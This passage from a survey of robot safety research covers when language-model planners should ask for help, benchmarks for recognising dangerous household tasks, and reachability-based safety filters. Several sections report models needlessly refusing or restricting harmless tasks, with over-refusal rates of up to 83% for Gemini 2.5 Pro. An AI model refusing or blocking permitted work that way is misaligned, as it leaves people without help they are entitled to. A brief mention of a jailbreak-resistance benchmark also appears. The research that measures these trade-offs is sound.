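| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of runs of the sorting task. When the researchers replaced the language model, PaLM 2, with the weaker GPT-3.5 and reran the kitchen planning without the robot, planning success stayed at 87% and the help rate rose to 86%. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

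In the kitchen test, a robot could have matched KnowNo by asking at random in 67% of cases, if it always showed the full list and always got a correct answer. It would have chosen the right plan in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 ≈ 87% of cases, the same as KnowNo. So in that test KnowNo gave people shorter lists to read, but it did not choose when to ask any better than chance.

An 85% success target is also unsuitable when errors are serious. If a question takes one minute and an error wastes 50, KnowNo's kitchen planning would use about 7 extra minutes per task (0.67 × 1 + 0.13 × 50), while asking every time would use one. Conformal prediction can meet the error rate a designer chooses, but the designer still has to choose it by weighing the burden of questions against the harm from errors.

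### Fewer needless questions

A robot should ask for help when a request is ambiguous, so its help rate alone cannot show whether it asks well. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore measured the share of clear requests on which the robot asked needlessly, and how often it was wrong when it did not ask.

Their method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. Beforehand, the model is given 400 tasks with the correct options and explains in writing why those options are correct. When a new request arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and puts their explanations in the prompt. The model then reasons about the new request before it scores the options. The researchers tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that included hazards such as metal in a microwave. The conformal versions had an 85% target.

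| Planner | Right option in the set | Help rate | Needless questions | Wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, without it | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Better reasoning removed most of the needless questions. It reduced confident mistakes less than it appears from the last column, because the introspective planner more often acted without asking. Both conformal planners made a confident mistake on about 8% of all tasks. The best planner in the table used no conformal prediction. It listed the options it judged valid, and it asked slightly more often than the conformal version, but on the right requests. However, it has no guarantee, and its designer cannot set an error rate in advance.

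Wang and colleagues changed the model's training instead. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right action and ignores how many rivals also pass the threshold. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for those rivals. If δ is the lowest confidence that gets an action into the set, the training program minimises

L = L_CE + λ · ψ · max(0, p_rival − δ),

where L_CE is the ordinary training loss, p_rival is the confidence in the strongest wrong action and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The factor ψ is near 1 when the right action is in the set and near 0 when it is not. The model thus learns to be right first, and to exclude rivals only once it is right. Since δ depends on the model, the program recalculates it at intervals during training.

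With a 95% target, the robot needed help on 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% after CoFineLLM training. Compared with ordinary training, CoFineLLM also raised the share of missions finished without any questions from 41.2% to 49.8%, and it cut the help rate from 11.7% to 6% on missions with unfamiliar objects and a different map. Ordinary training alone accounted for most of the reduction in help, since the untrained model needed help on every step.

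In the same experiments, the CoFineLLM planner asked questions much more often as the target rose, going from 1.0% of steps at a target of 85% to 4.4% at 90%, 9.7% at 95% and 13.3% at 96%. At the 96% target, its advantage over ordinary training had shrunk to about one percentage point. The experiments used a one-billion-parameter model in a small grid with six possible actions, a much easier setting than a kitchen.

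### Calibrating on complete runs

In the kitchen test, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time. The 11-point difference comes from failures of execution, which its guarantee does not cover. Calibrating each movement separately would not eliminate this difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be accurate at every step but a poor guide to whole runs. For example, if a robot is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps, about 60% of its runs will be free of errors if the errors are independent, but 95% will be if the errors all fall in the same few runs.

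Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the problem by calibrating on finished tasks. They attach a small network to a VLA to estimate how far the robot's next movement will be from the one an expert would make. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot requests the expert's movement and makes it.

To find the threshold, they run complete tasks with each of ten candidate values and count the failures. Each value needs its own runs because an extra question early in a task changes what the robot encounters later. For each candidate, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly the permitted maximum. The candidate passes if that probability is at most 0.5%, which is a 5% allowance for error divided equally among the ten candidates. From the candidates that pass,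 they choose the one with which the robot asked the fewest questions.

If the permitted failure rate is 10%, even 50 runs without a failure would narrowly fail this test, because a robot that fails at that rate has a 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52%, chance of producing them. Extra calibration runs are worth doing because the robot then asks fewer questions. It asked at 55.1% of its decision points with 50 runs and at 45.9% with 400, while success stayed at about 72%.

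On a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, a VLA called π0-FAST succeeded in 62.8% of runs without help and 72.0% when it could ask for help, which it did at 49.0% of decision points. Asking at random at the same rate gave only 65.5%, so the timing of the questions did matter here. Two other VLAs gained about 11 percentage points each while asking at 20.8% and 33.3% of decision points. Success rates reached their targets in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group, though the targets were modest, between 35% and 80%.

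The "expert" in these tests was another trained policy, which answers instantly and doesn't tire as a person would. A person who had to supply every second movement would in effect be operating the robot by remote control. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST requested help at 66.3% of decision points and still failed more often than it succeeded. More encouragingly, when Liu and colleagues stored the expert's corrections for the VLA to use in similar situations, success rose over successive rounds and the robot requested help less often.

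### What the guarantee covers

A 90% guarantee is an average over situations, so a robot can meet it by keeping the right option on its list 95% of the time for the easiest 90% of requests and 45% of the time for the rest. The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts metal in the microwave. If the right option is missing but the robot asks for help, the person can still stop it. A miss is dangerous when the list contains only one option and it is wrong, because the robot then acts without giving anyone a chance to object.

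The average also covers all the calibration sets the designers might have collected, but a real robot has only one. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the true rate varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a robot with an unlucky set may have a true rate of 85%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which halves that spread, and set a slightly stricter threshold so that the true rate would reach the target with 99% confidence. Labelling the examples took them about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

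The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated in an office kitchen is not guaranteed to work in a hospital, or in the same kitchen after someone fits an induction hob. CoFineLLM's planner did stay above its 95% target among unfamiliar objects, but this was not mathematically guaranteed. Changing the robot itself also breaks the match, so Liu and colleagues had to recalibrate with fresh runs each time they added corrections to the VLA's memory. Some safety filters instead adjust their thresholds continually, using a variant called adaptive conformal inference.

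Finally, the guarantee assumes that someone will answer and that the answer will be correct. If people got one question in twenty wrong, the success rate of a robot with a 67% help rate would fall by up to about 3 percentage points. The formula also does not include delay, although a robot holding a hot pan cannot wait long. Delays grow when many machines ask at once, as driverless cars did during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

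### Ambiguous requests and incapable robots

A robot may be uncertain because the request is ambiguous or because it lacks a skill or a fact. "Put the cup in a bin" is ambiguous when there are two bins, and the person can settle it with one sentence. If the robot cannot fit a peg into a hole, it needs practice or someone to guide its arm, and a verbal answer will not help. If it is unsure about a fact, such as whether a cloth is clean, looking again may be easier than asking. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate types of uncertainty and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in critical systems.

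In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) distinguish ambiguity from incapacity by examining what the policy can do. The policy proposes ten possible movements. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. These descriptions and "none of the above" become the options in a multiple-choice question, which conformal prediction narrows to a smaller set. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and it learns from the correction.

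The method depends on the model not settling on an answer too early. Suppose somebody asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that picks the best match will choose that hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the movements under each one. Because the person may be left-handed, in which case none of the movements would be right, the model gives "none of the above" a substantial probability.

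When a real arm placed a cup in one of two bins, people intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. For a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The researchers counted each spoken question as a single step of intervention, which makes their method look slightly better than it is if answering takes longer. The third method's rates were much higher because copies of a policy can disagree about a movement even when every version would work, as there are many good ways to grasp a cup.

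### What questions cost people

The longest field experience comes from the CoBots, four wheeled robots without arms. *CoBots*, by Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, reports that they covered more than 1,000 km in office buildings over three years. According to *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019), they asked passers-by to press lift buttons and put objects in their baskets. They asked because they could not do these things themselves, not because they were uncertain. The help made them more useful, since without it they would have had to stay on one floor. *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early test in which a CoBot and visitors helped each other. The robot accompanied the visitors around a building while receiving different levels of help with finding its way.

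A robot that relies on passers-by has to find one first. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) notes that people will go only a limited distance to help, which restricts where the robot can usefully look. It also cites work by Rosenthal and colleagues in which a robot planned its search based on where offices were and how likely their occupants were to be there. Searching this way could find a helper sooner than waiting where the problem arose.

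A robot's wording also affects how much help it gets. A robot called ROBO-GUIDE led visitors through a building with several floors but could not call the lift. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports that people helped the robot more when it stated its limitations, but that stating its intentions did not have this effect.

These studies examine whether a stranger will help a robot once. There is little evidence on how an owner responds to repeated questions, perhaps a hundred in a week. The experiments with KnowNo and its successors report how often a robot asks, but they generally assume the answers or take them from a program. They do not report workload, trust or whether people keep using the robot. If a robot asked about 58% of steps, as KnowNo did, a job with 200 decisions would require 116 answers, which would take almost two hours at a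 minute each. At CoFineLLM's rate of 9.7%, the same job would require about 19.

Those totals assume that every question burdens the person equally, which is doubtful. An interruption is a burden beyond the time it takes to reply, and people who have approved the robot's first suggestion fifty times may stop reading the list. Wrong answers would then become more common for the robots that ask most, whose guarantees depend most heavily on right answers. A designer who sets c at one minute for every question, regardless of how many came before, has probably set it too low.

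## Recognising a dangerous task without refusing harmless ones

A clear request can still be dangerous. If someone asks a robot to take a bowl of peanuts to a guest, the robot has nothing to clarify, and it may cross the room without touching anything. But if the guest is allergic to peanuts, delivering them causes harm. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that follows from what objects and instructions mean, rather than from collisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that robotics safety research was mostly about collisions until recently. That changed when language models began to control robots that can touch people and things.

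A robot could avoid all semantic harm by refusing every request, so any method for recognising dangerous tasks has to be tested on harmless ones too.

### Four separate abilities

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to water plants on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. To notice the hazard, the robot has to connect the water, the plants and the strip, none of which is dangerous alone. It then has to find a safe way to do the task, such as moving the strip first. It should refuse only if there is no safe way or if the goal itself is harmful, such as pouring water on the strip.

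Judging that a task is impossible is a separate ability. If a plant pot weighs 30 kg and the robot can lift 20 kg, a request to move it is innocent, but the robot may drop the pot if it tries.

A robot can have some of these abilities without the others. If it notices hazards but cannot plan around them, it has to refuse the task or call someone each time, and the plants don't get watered.

### Why most refusals can be mistaken

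Suppose a household gives a robot 1,000 instructions, of which ten are hazardous. A model that judges each instruction catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. On average it refuses 9.5 hazardous instructions and 49.5 harmless ones, so about five refusals in six are mistaken. If b is the share of instructions that are hazardous, r the share of hazards caught and f the false-refusal rate, then

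share of refusals that are mistaken = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb].

For even half of the refusals to be justified in this household, f would have to fall below 1%.

The judge prevents 9.5 harms but causes 49.5 needless refusals, so it is still worth having if the average harm is more than about five times as bad as a needless refusal. A kitchen fire is easily that bad, but a stained tablecloth may not be. The trade-off improves if the robot asks "Are you sure?" instead of refusing, because a needless question is usually less of a problem than an undone job.

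A test containing only hazards would give this judge 95%, and it would give 100% to a robot that refused everything.

### Rules in ordinary language

One way to make a model recognise hazards is to give it written rules, known as a robot constitution. The rules are in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them into temporal logic, but the model has to interpret them correctly. Sermanet and colleagues generated constitutions automatically from images, hospital injury reports and a model's recall of science fiction. For example, a report of a small child swallowing a grandparent's pill might lead to the rule "keep medicines away from children".

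That rule would also stop the robot from bringing a sick child a prescribed dose. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added an automatic revision process that makes the rules more nuanced. Here, it might add an exception for medicine that a parent has requested. They also compared constitutions of different lengths to examine the trade-off between general and specific rules. A general rule such as "do not cause injury" covers unforeseen situations but gives little guidance, while a long list of specific rules helps only in the situations it covers.

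"Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" tests constitutions, or sets of written rules for robots, on the first ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about whether a robot's behaviour would be safe and desirable. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none. However, this single rate combines missed hazards with false refusals, which would affect a household very differently.

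### Training a model on the robot's limits

Some rules depend on the robot's body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply such rules to visual input. In one example, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. The model receives these limits and a picture, and must estimate each object's weight from its appearance to point to the ones the robot may lift.

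This test, one of three parts of ASIMOV 2.0, has 164 pairs of images and constraints. A model breaks a constraint if any of its points lands on a forbidden object, and models available in September 2025 did so in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In another example, the gripper was a simple clamp that could not hold an object off-centre, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip.

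The images contained permitted objects as well as forbidden ones, but the violation rate counts only the forbidden ones. A model that pointed at nothing would therefore get a perfect score but be useless for moving boxes. People had also marked the permitted objects in each image, so a second score could count the safe objects the model left out.

Jindal and colleagues found that models did better when they had more time to reason before answering. They then trained models, first on examples that included written reasoning about a robot's limits and then with reinforcement learning. These models outperformed every leading model in the comparison. But reasoning takes time, and the small, fast models that suit a robot's onboard computer generally scored lower than the large ones.

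The other two parts of ASIMOV 2.0 use American hospital injury reports. In 319 written scenarios, the three leading models identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would reduce the danger, increase it or make no difference, and the best model was right 74% of the time. These scenarios do include helpful actions, so a model that called everything dangerous would do badly.

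The third part has 287 generated videos in which safe situations turn dangerous. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower at recognising risks in the videos than in text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. Models also had to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Timing affects usefulness as well as safety, because a robot that always intervened early would keep interrupting people who were in no danger. But the videos were made to end in danger, so they are a poor test of how often a robot would interrupt people needlessly.

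### A separate judge for each action

Designers can add a guardrail, a second model that judges each action the planner proposes, instead of relying on the planner to recognise hazards. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one guardrail, *RoboGuard*, as checking whole plans against temporal rules made for the situation. Another, *RoboSafe*, checks the next action and the recent history, and can block the action or request a new plan.

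Choi and colleagues built a guardrail called EMBGuard from two small vision-language models. Given a picture and a proposed action, it decides whether the action is risky. If so, it names the type of risk and describes the hazard.

The training data had to teach the model that an action isn't necessarily risky just because the picture contains a hazard. Choi and colleagues started with scenarios such as the power strip below the plants and varied them. In some versions, the scene has several hazards and the action sets off only one. In others, the action avoids the hazard, as when the robot moves the strip away. In others still, the strip is gone and the robot can water the plants safely. This gave 15,100 pairs of images and actions, nearly half of them harmless.

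The test on real photographs had 329 cases, again both risky and harmless. The larger EMBGuard model classified 54.3% correctly, close to the far bigger GPT-5.1 (55.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%). None of these results is good, since guessing would be right about half the time. On a smaller sample from the same test, people scored 85.6%, GPT-5.1 55.5% and EMBGuard 50.5%.

The larger models' main error was excessive caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the harmless cases risky. In a separate test on simulated household plans, where most steps were safe, it caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms and took about 0.7 seconds per judgement, which is fast enough for many household steps. Its accuracy on photographs suggests that, in exchange, it missed more hazards.

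A guardrail's explanation of a danger can help the robot finish the job. Choi and colleagues gave planners a guardrail's description of the danger and checked whether they chose the same precaution as people had. The planners did so 90.4% of the time when the guardrail had correctly identified both the type of risk and the specific hazard. The figure fell to 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. In one case, a guardrail misclassified the electrical danger of a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping risk, which led to a generic precaution that didn't address the electricity.

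### Tests that include harmless tasks

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests judgement and planning separately. The first test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, each with a written description of a household scene. The same action can be safe in one scene and unsafe in another. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is dangerous only while the burner is hot.

The last two columns of the table apply each model's rates to the household with ten hazardous instructions in 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because Farag and colleagues chose varied examples rather than typical ones.

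| Model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions rejected | Hazards caught, of 10 | Mistaken refusals, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 9.9 | 225 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 16.0% | 9.7 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 9.6 | 212 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 9.2 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% | 7.8 | 103 |

Replacing Qwen3-32B with Gemini 3 Pro would catch less than one extra hazard and add about 160 mistaken refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the hazard. GPT-4.1 is a worse judge than Qwen3-32B because it misses more hazards and rejects more safe actions.

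The models' detection rates did not rise steadily with severity. They dipped for some serious hazards, such as turning on a microwave with a sponge inside, although a judge should ideally be strictest about the worst ones.

The second CAPSafe test has 243 household tasks with an average of 12 potential hazards each. The robot may find a metal spoon in the microwave or an expired potato, and it must not leave the stove on afterwards. Every task has at least one safe plan, so a model that always refused would score zero. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 78.2% of its plans both safe and successful. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge of single actions, but only about half of its plans were free of hazards, and fewer than a third were both safe and successful.

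Farag and colleagues also had the models review their plans for hazards before the simulator ran them. The review raised the share of GPT-5 mini's plans without a hazard from 60.9% to 70.0%, but lowered the share that completed the task from 79.8% to 60.9%. The share that did both fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. A safety review can therefore make a robot more or less useful, depending on how well the model fixes the hazards it finds.

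*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives models a wider choice of responses. For a single image, a model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or do the task under stated safety constraints. For a sequence of images from a task in progress, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. The benchmark has 1,092 single images and 540 sequences, and includes tasks for which the right response is to proceed.

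A decision counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action. "Wrongly proceeded" in the table means the model went ahead when it should have refused, asked, added a constraint or handed over. "Needlessly restricted" means it did anything other than proceed with a harmless task, so the figure includes needless questions and precautions as well as refusals.

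| Model | Images: correct | Images: wrongly proceeded | Images: needlessly restricted | Sequences: correct | Sequences: wrongly proceeded | Sequences: needlessly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 37.0% | 10.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
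| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 7.0% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, and GPT-6 Astra almost never did. Both erred more often by being too cautious, though they were much less cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is over a year older. The percentages for sequences all fit a total of 57 harmless cases, so a ten-point difference between two models could be chance.

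A model may identify a danger correctly and still propose an inadequate way to handle it. On sequences that called for a safety constraint, when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk correctly, its proposed action or constraints were inadequate 27.1% of the time.

The last two rows show how a small model changed after Cui and colleagues gave it safety training on 40,000 examples. On single images, it wrongly proceeded far less often and still restricted fewer harmless tasks than the large models did. On sequences, it never wrongly proceeded after training, but it restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks. It also handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1%. The overall score still doubled, so the excessive restriction of harmless tasks is visible only when those tasks are counted separately.

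### Policies that cannot refuse

The models in these tests answer in words, but a VLA produces movements and usually has no way to decline. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines what VLAs do when an instruction contradicts itself, names an absent object, describes a position wrongly or asks for something physically impossible. It contains 1,413 such tasks in simulation, each paired with a valid version that starts from the same scene.

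Eight VLAs often ignored the problem and did the familiar task. π0.5 completed the original task in 94.5% of runs with valid instructions and 77.2% of runs with invalid ones, while OpenVLA's rate dropped from 78.7% to 22.5%. Hou and colleagues compared the arm's movements in cases where a VLA had succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the invalid one. In the failed runs, OpenVLA's arm still approached the original object about 69% as far as in the valid runs, on average, and its movements were only 37% weaker. The other VLAs were similar. Many of these failures were therefore unsuccessful attempts at the original task, and a test that counted them as refusals would overstate how often the VLAs recognised a conflict.

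Telling the VLAs to check the instruction and hold back if it was invalid did not reliably help. The prompt reduced how often π0-FAST completed the original task under an invalid instruction by 20.8 percentage points, but it also reduced success on valid tasks by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 points on invalid tasks and 20.2 on valid ones. The prompt mostly made these two policies worse at tasks in general, which Hou and colleagues could see only because they also tested it on valid tasks.

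### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

If a VLA cannot refuse a dangerous task, another part of the robot has to. In Gemini Robotics 2, the planner, ER 2, does this. Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with the July 2026 release to test it. Parada explains that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls (commands that start a VLA or another program), can predict that a task is impossible, and asks for human help when uncertain. A high score for refusing unsafe calls is informative only alongside the share of safe calls that the planner allows.

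In DeepMind's July 2026 safety results, ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. Because work resumes automatically, a false alarm causes only a short pause, whereas a robot that waited for someone to restart it could stand idle for an afternoon.

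Google DeepMind does not treat these gains as sufficient for dangerous work. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including in healthcare and transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another may cover.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November release as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of how well robotics systems withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

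This figure is impressive for deliberate attacks, but it has little bearing on the request for peanuts, since the person asking is not trying to trick anyone. It also does not measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests. A request for "the big knife" may come from an attacker or from someone who wants to cut a melon, and a model can resist more attacks by refusing both more often.

### One set of rules for different homes

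A rule against serving peanuts would protect an allergic guest but annoy households where no one has allergies. The rule "do not serve people food they are allergic to" suits both, provided the robot knows who is allergic. Robots can handle much of the difference between homes this way, by combining shared rules with facts about each household. The robot then has to collect those facts and keep them up to date, which means asking the household more questions.

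Other differences concern the rules themselves, such as whether a family lets a ten-year-old use a sharp knife. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because rules have to fit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. They argue that written constitutions suit this purpose because people can read and change them. A parent can edit a sentence about knives more easily than retrain a model. But a household might also remove a rule it needs, perhaps after too many false refusals.

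Benchmarks also reflect local assumptions. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that CAPSafe mainly reflects European and North American homes, so a model could score well on it but misjudge ordinary practice elsewhere. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model under set conditions but does not determine what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A care home that forbids robots to handle medicines needs that rule enforced even if the model has a perfect score.

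### Whether good answers lead to safe behaviour

Most of these tests ask a model about a situation and grade the answer, which is an imperfect guide to behaviour. On the two CAPSafe tests, Qwen3-32B was the best judge of single actions but often failed to apply that judgement across a whole plan, even when its prompt included safety guidelines and examples of plans that avoided hazards. Plans are also an imperfect guide to movements, because a planner can correctly reject an instruction that the VLA beneath it would have carried out.

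Answers may also depend less on the picture than they seem to. When Cui and colleagues removed the images from their single-image test, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3% of the decisions completely right, compared with 50.3% with both the image and the instruction. Wording alone is often enough to recognise a harmful request, but not a hazard that appears only in the image, such as a power strip the instruction doesn't mention.

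Testing on generated images is another source of doubt. EMBGuard's larger model was right 71.2% of the time on generated images like those it had trained on, but 54.3% on photographs. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, so generated images may be good enough for ranking models even if they overstate how well each would do in a real kitchen. Choi and colleagues also note that a guardrail cannot assess anything outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove.

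CAPSafe used written scenes, EmbodiSafety used generated images, and EMBGuard and ConflictVLA-Bench used only photographs and simulation. None of them compared a model's answers with a physical robot's behaviour on the same requests. Such a comparison would need to give both the model and the robot harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise the robot could match the model's safe answers by standing still.

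## Overriding unsafe movements as they happen

A robot can accept a harmless request, plan sensible steps and still hurt someone by the way it moves. For example, a robot carrying a tray across a kitchen could round the table at full speed and hit a child sitting on the floor behind the table. A guardrail that judges each planned step is too slow to prevent this, since a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 70 cm in the time EMBGuard needs for one judgement. A safety filter checks the robot's movement commands, usually many times a second, and replaces any that would lead to harm. It can therefore protect people even from a VLA that has no way to refuse a task.

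### Failure sets and safe sets

The precise terms come from *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023). The failure set F contains every state that must never occur, such as the robot touching a wall. Designers often describe F with a margin function g(x), which is negative exactly when the state x is in F. For collisions, g can be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Keeping the robot out of F for the next moment is not enough, because it may already be moving too fast to stop before it enters F. For example, a wheeled robot that can brake at 1 m/s² might be driving straight at an obstacle 0.8 m away. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.5 m, which leaves 0.3 m to spare. At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.125 m, so even if it brakes fully, it will hit the obstacle 0.7 seconds later at 0.8 m/s.

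Choudhary (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, calls such states irrecoverable. A robot's speed can make a collision unavoidable, but so can the direction it faces or something moving towards it, as Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

A safe set Ω leaves out the irrecoverable states as well as the failures. It has no state in common with F, and some policy π can keep the robot inside it for ever. If f is the model that predicts the next state, this means that

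f(x, π(x), d) is in Ω, for every x in Ω and every disturbance d in D.

The disturbance d stands for whatever the model cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor, and D is the range of disturbances the designers allow for.

It is easy to find a safe set but harder to find a useful one. All the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, and the robot can stay in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues observe that some customers would return a robot that never moves. Designers therefore want the maximal safe set Ω*, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. If the robot in the example can only drive along a straight line, Ω* contains the states in which h = d − v²/(2a) is at least zero, where d is now the distance to the obstacle. At 0.8 m and 1 m/s, h is 0.3 m. A robot that could also swerve would have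 a larger maximal safe set.

The failure set must exclude any contact the job requires. A filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop a robot's hand just before it reached the switch it was meant to press. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated humanoid whose filter takes its constraints from an onboard camera but leaves out the object the operator has selected.

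### The parts of a filter

Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a fallback, a monitor and an intervention scheme. The fallback is a policy meant to keep the robot safe, such as full braking. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. The intervention scheme changes the action if the test fails, either by switching to the fallback or by finding a similar action that passes.

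If the fallback can keep the robot safe from where it starts, the filter can keep it safe at every later step. The filter permits an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterward. The fallback's own next action always meets this condition, so the robot always has at least one safe action available. The robot may never need the fallback, just as a careful driver always leaves room for an emergency stop but may never need to make one.

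The proof holds for any policy that proposes the actions, even an untrained or hostile one. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024), a person repeatedly tried to steer a robot dog into a pillar, and the filter made it veer away each time.

A least-restrictive filter allows every action that keeps the robot in the maximal safe set, whatever disturbance follows. It need not reduce the reward that the robot can safely earn, but for most robots nobody can compute the filter exactly. Reachability analysis, barrier functions and predictive filters are three ways to approximate it.

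### Computing the maximal safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the maximal safe set by working backwards from failure. The calculation covers H time steps. At the last step, the value of each state is its margin, V_H(x) = g(x). For each earlier step k, a program computes

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }.

The inner part assumes that the robot chooses the best action u and then meets the worst disturbance d. The outer minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way, even if the margin later grows. The program repeats the step until the values stop changing. The final V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from x, if it acts as well as possible under the worst disturbances. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form Ω*.

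In the braking example, g is the distance to the obstacle. The robot's best option is to brake fully, which stops it with 0.3 m left, so V is 0.3 m, the same as h. The filter allows any action whose worst possible next state has V ≥ 0 and otherwise applies the action that keeps V highest. If the robot holds its speed, the filter does nothing for 0.3 seconds and then applies full braking at 0.5 m. With no disturbances, the robot would stop just as it reached the obstacle, so designers would measure d from a buffer around it. Waiting until the last moment can make a robot jerk near the edge of the safe set, as control switches between its own policy and the fallback.

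Designers must supply a model of how the robot moves and a bound on the disturbances. The program then needs a value for every point on a grid of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 values and six require a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, but a robot dog may have 36.

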